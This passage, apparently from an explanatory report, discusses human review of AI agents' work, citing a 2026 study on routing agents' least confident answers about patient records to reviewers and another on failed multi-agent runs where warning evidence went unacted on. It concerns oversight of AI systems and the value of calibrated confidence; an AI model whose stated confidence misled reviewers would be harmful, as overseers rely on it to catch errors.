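People also supervise software agents, AI systems that carry out office tasks in many steps, and can often review the finished work instead of having to react in seconds. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents on 750 questions about patients' records, with a rule that sent an agent's least confident answers to a human reviewer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of those from Sonnet 5, whose stated confidence better predicted its mistakes. For a target of 85%, they would have to review over 90% of any agent's answers. These figures assume that reviewers get 90% of cases right. If they got fewer than about 80% right, GPT-5.4 would miss even the 76% target. Reviewers may also need to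 see more than the final answer. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), an AI annotator examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that evidence against the error had appeared before the failure in 72% of them. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on the evidence. The annotator judged that human review could have reached a third of the failures, but no people took part in the runs, so human reviewers' actual *q* is unknown.
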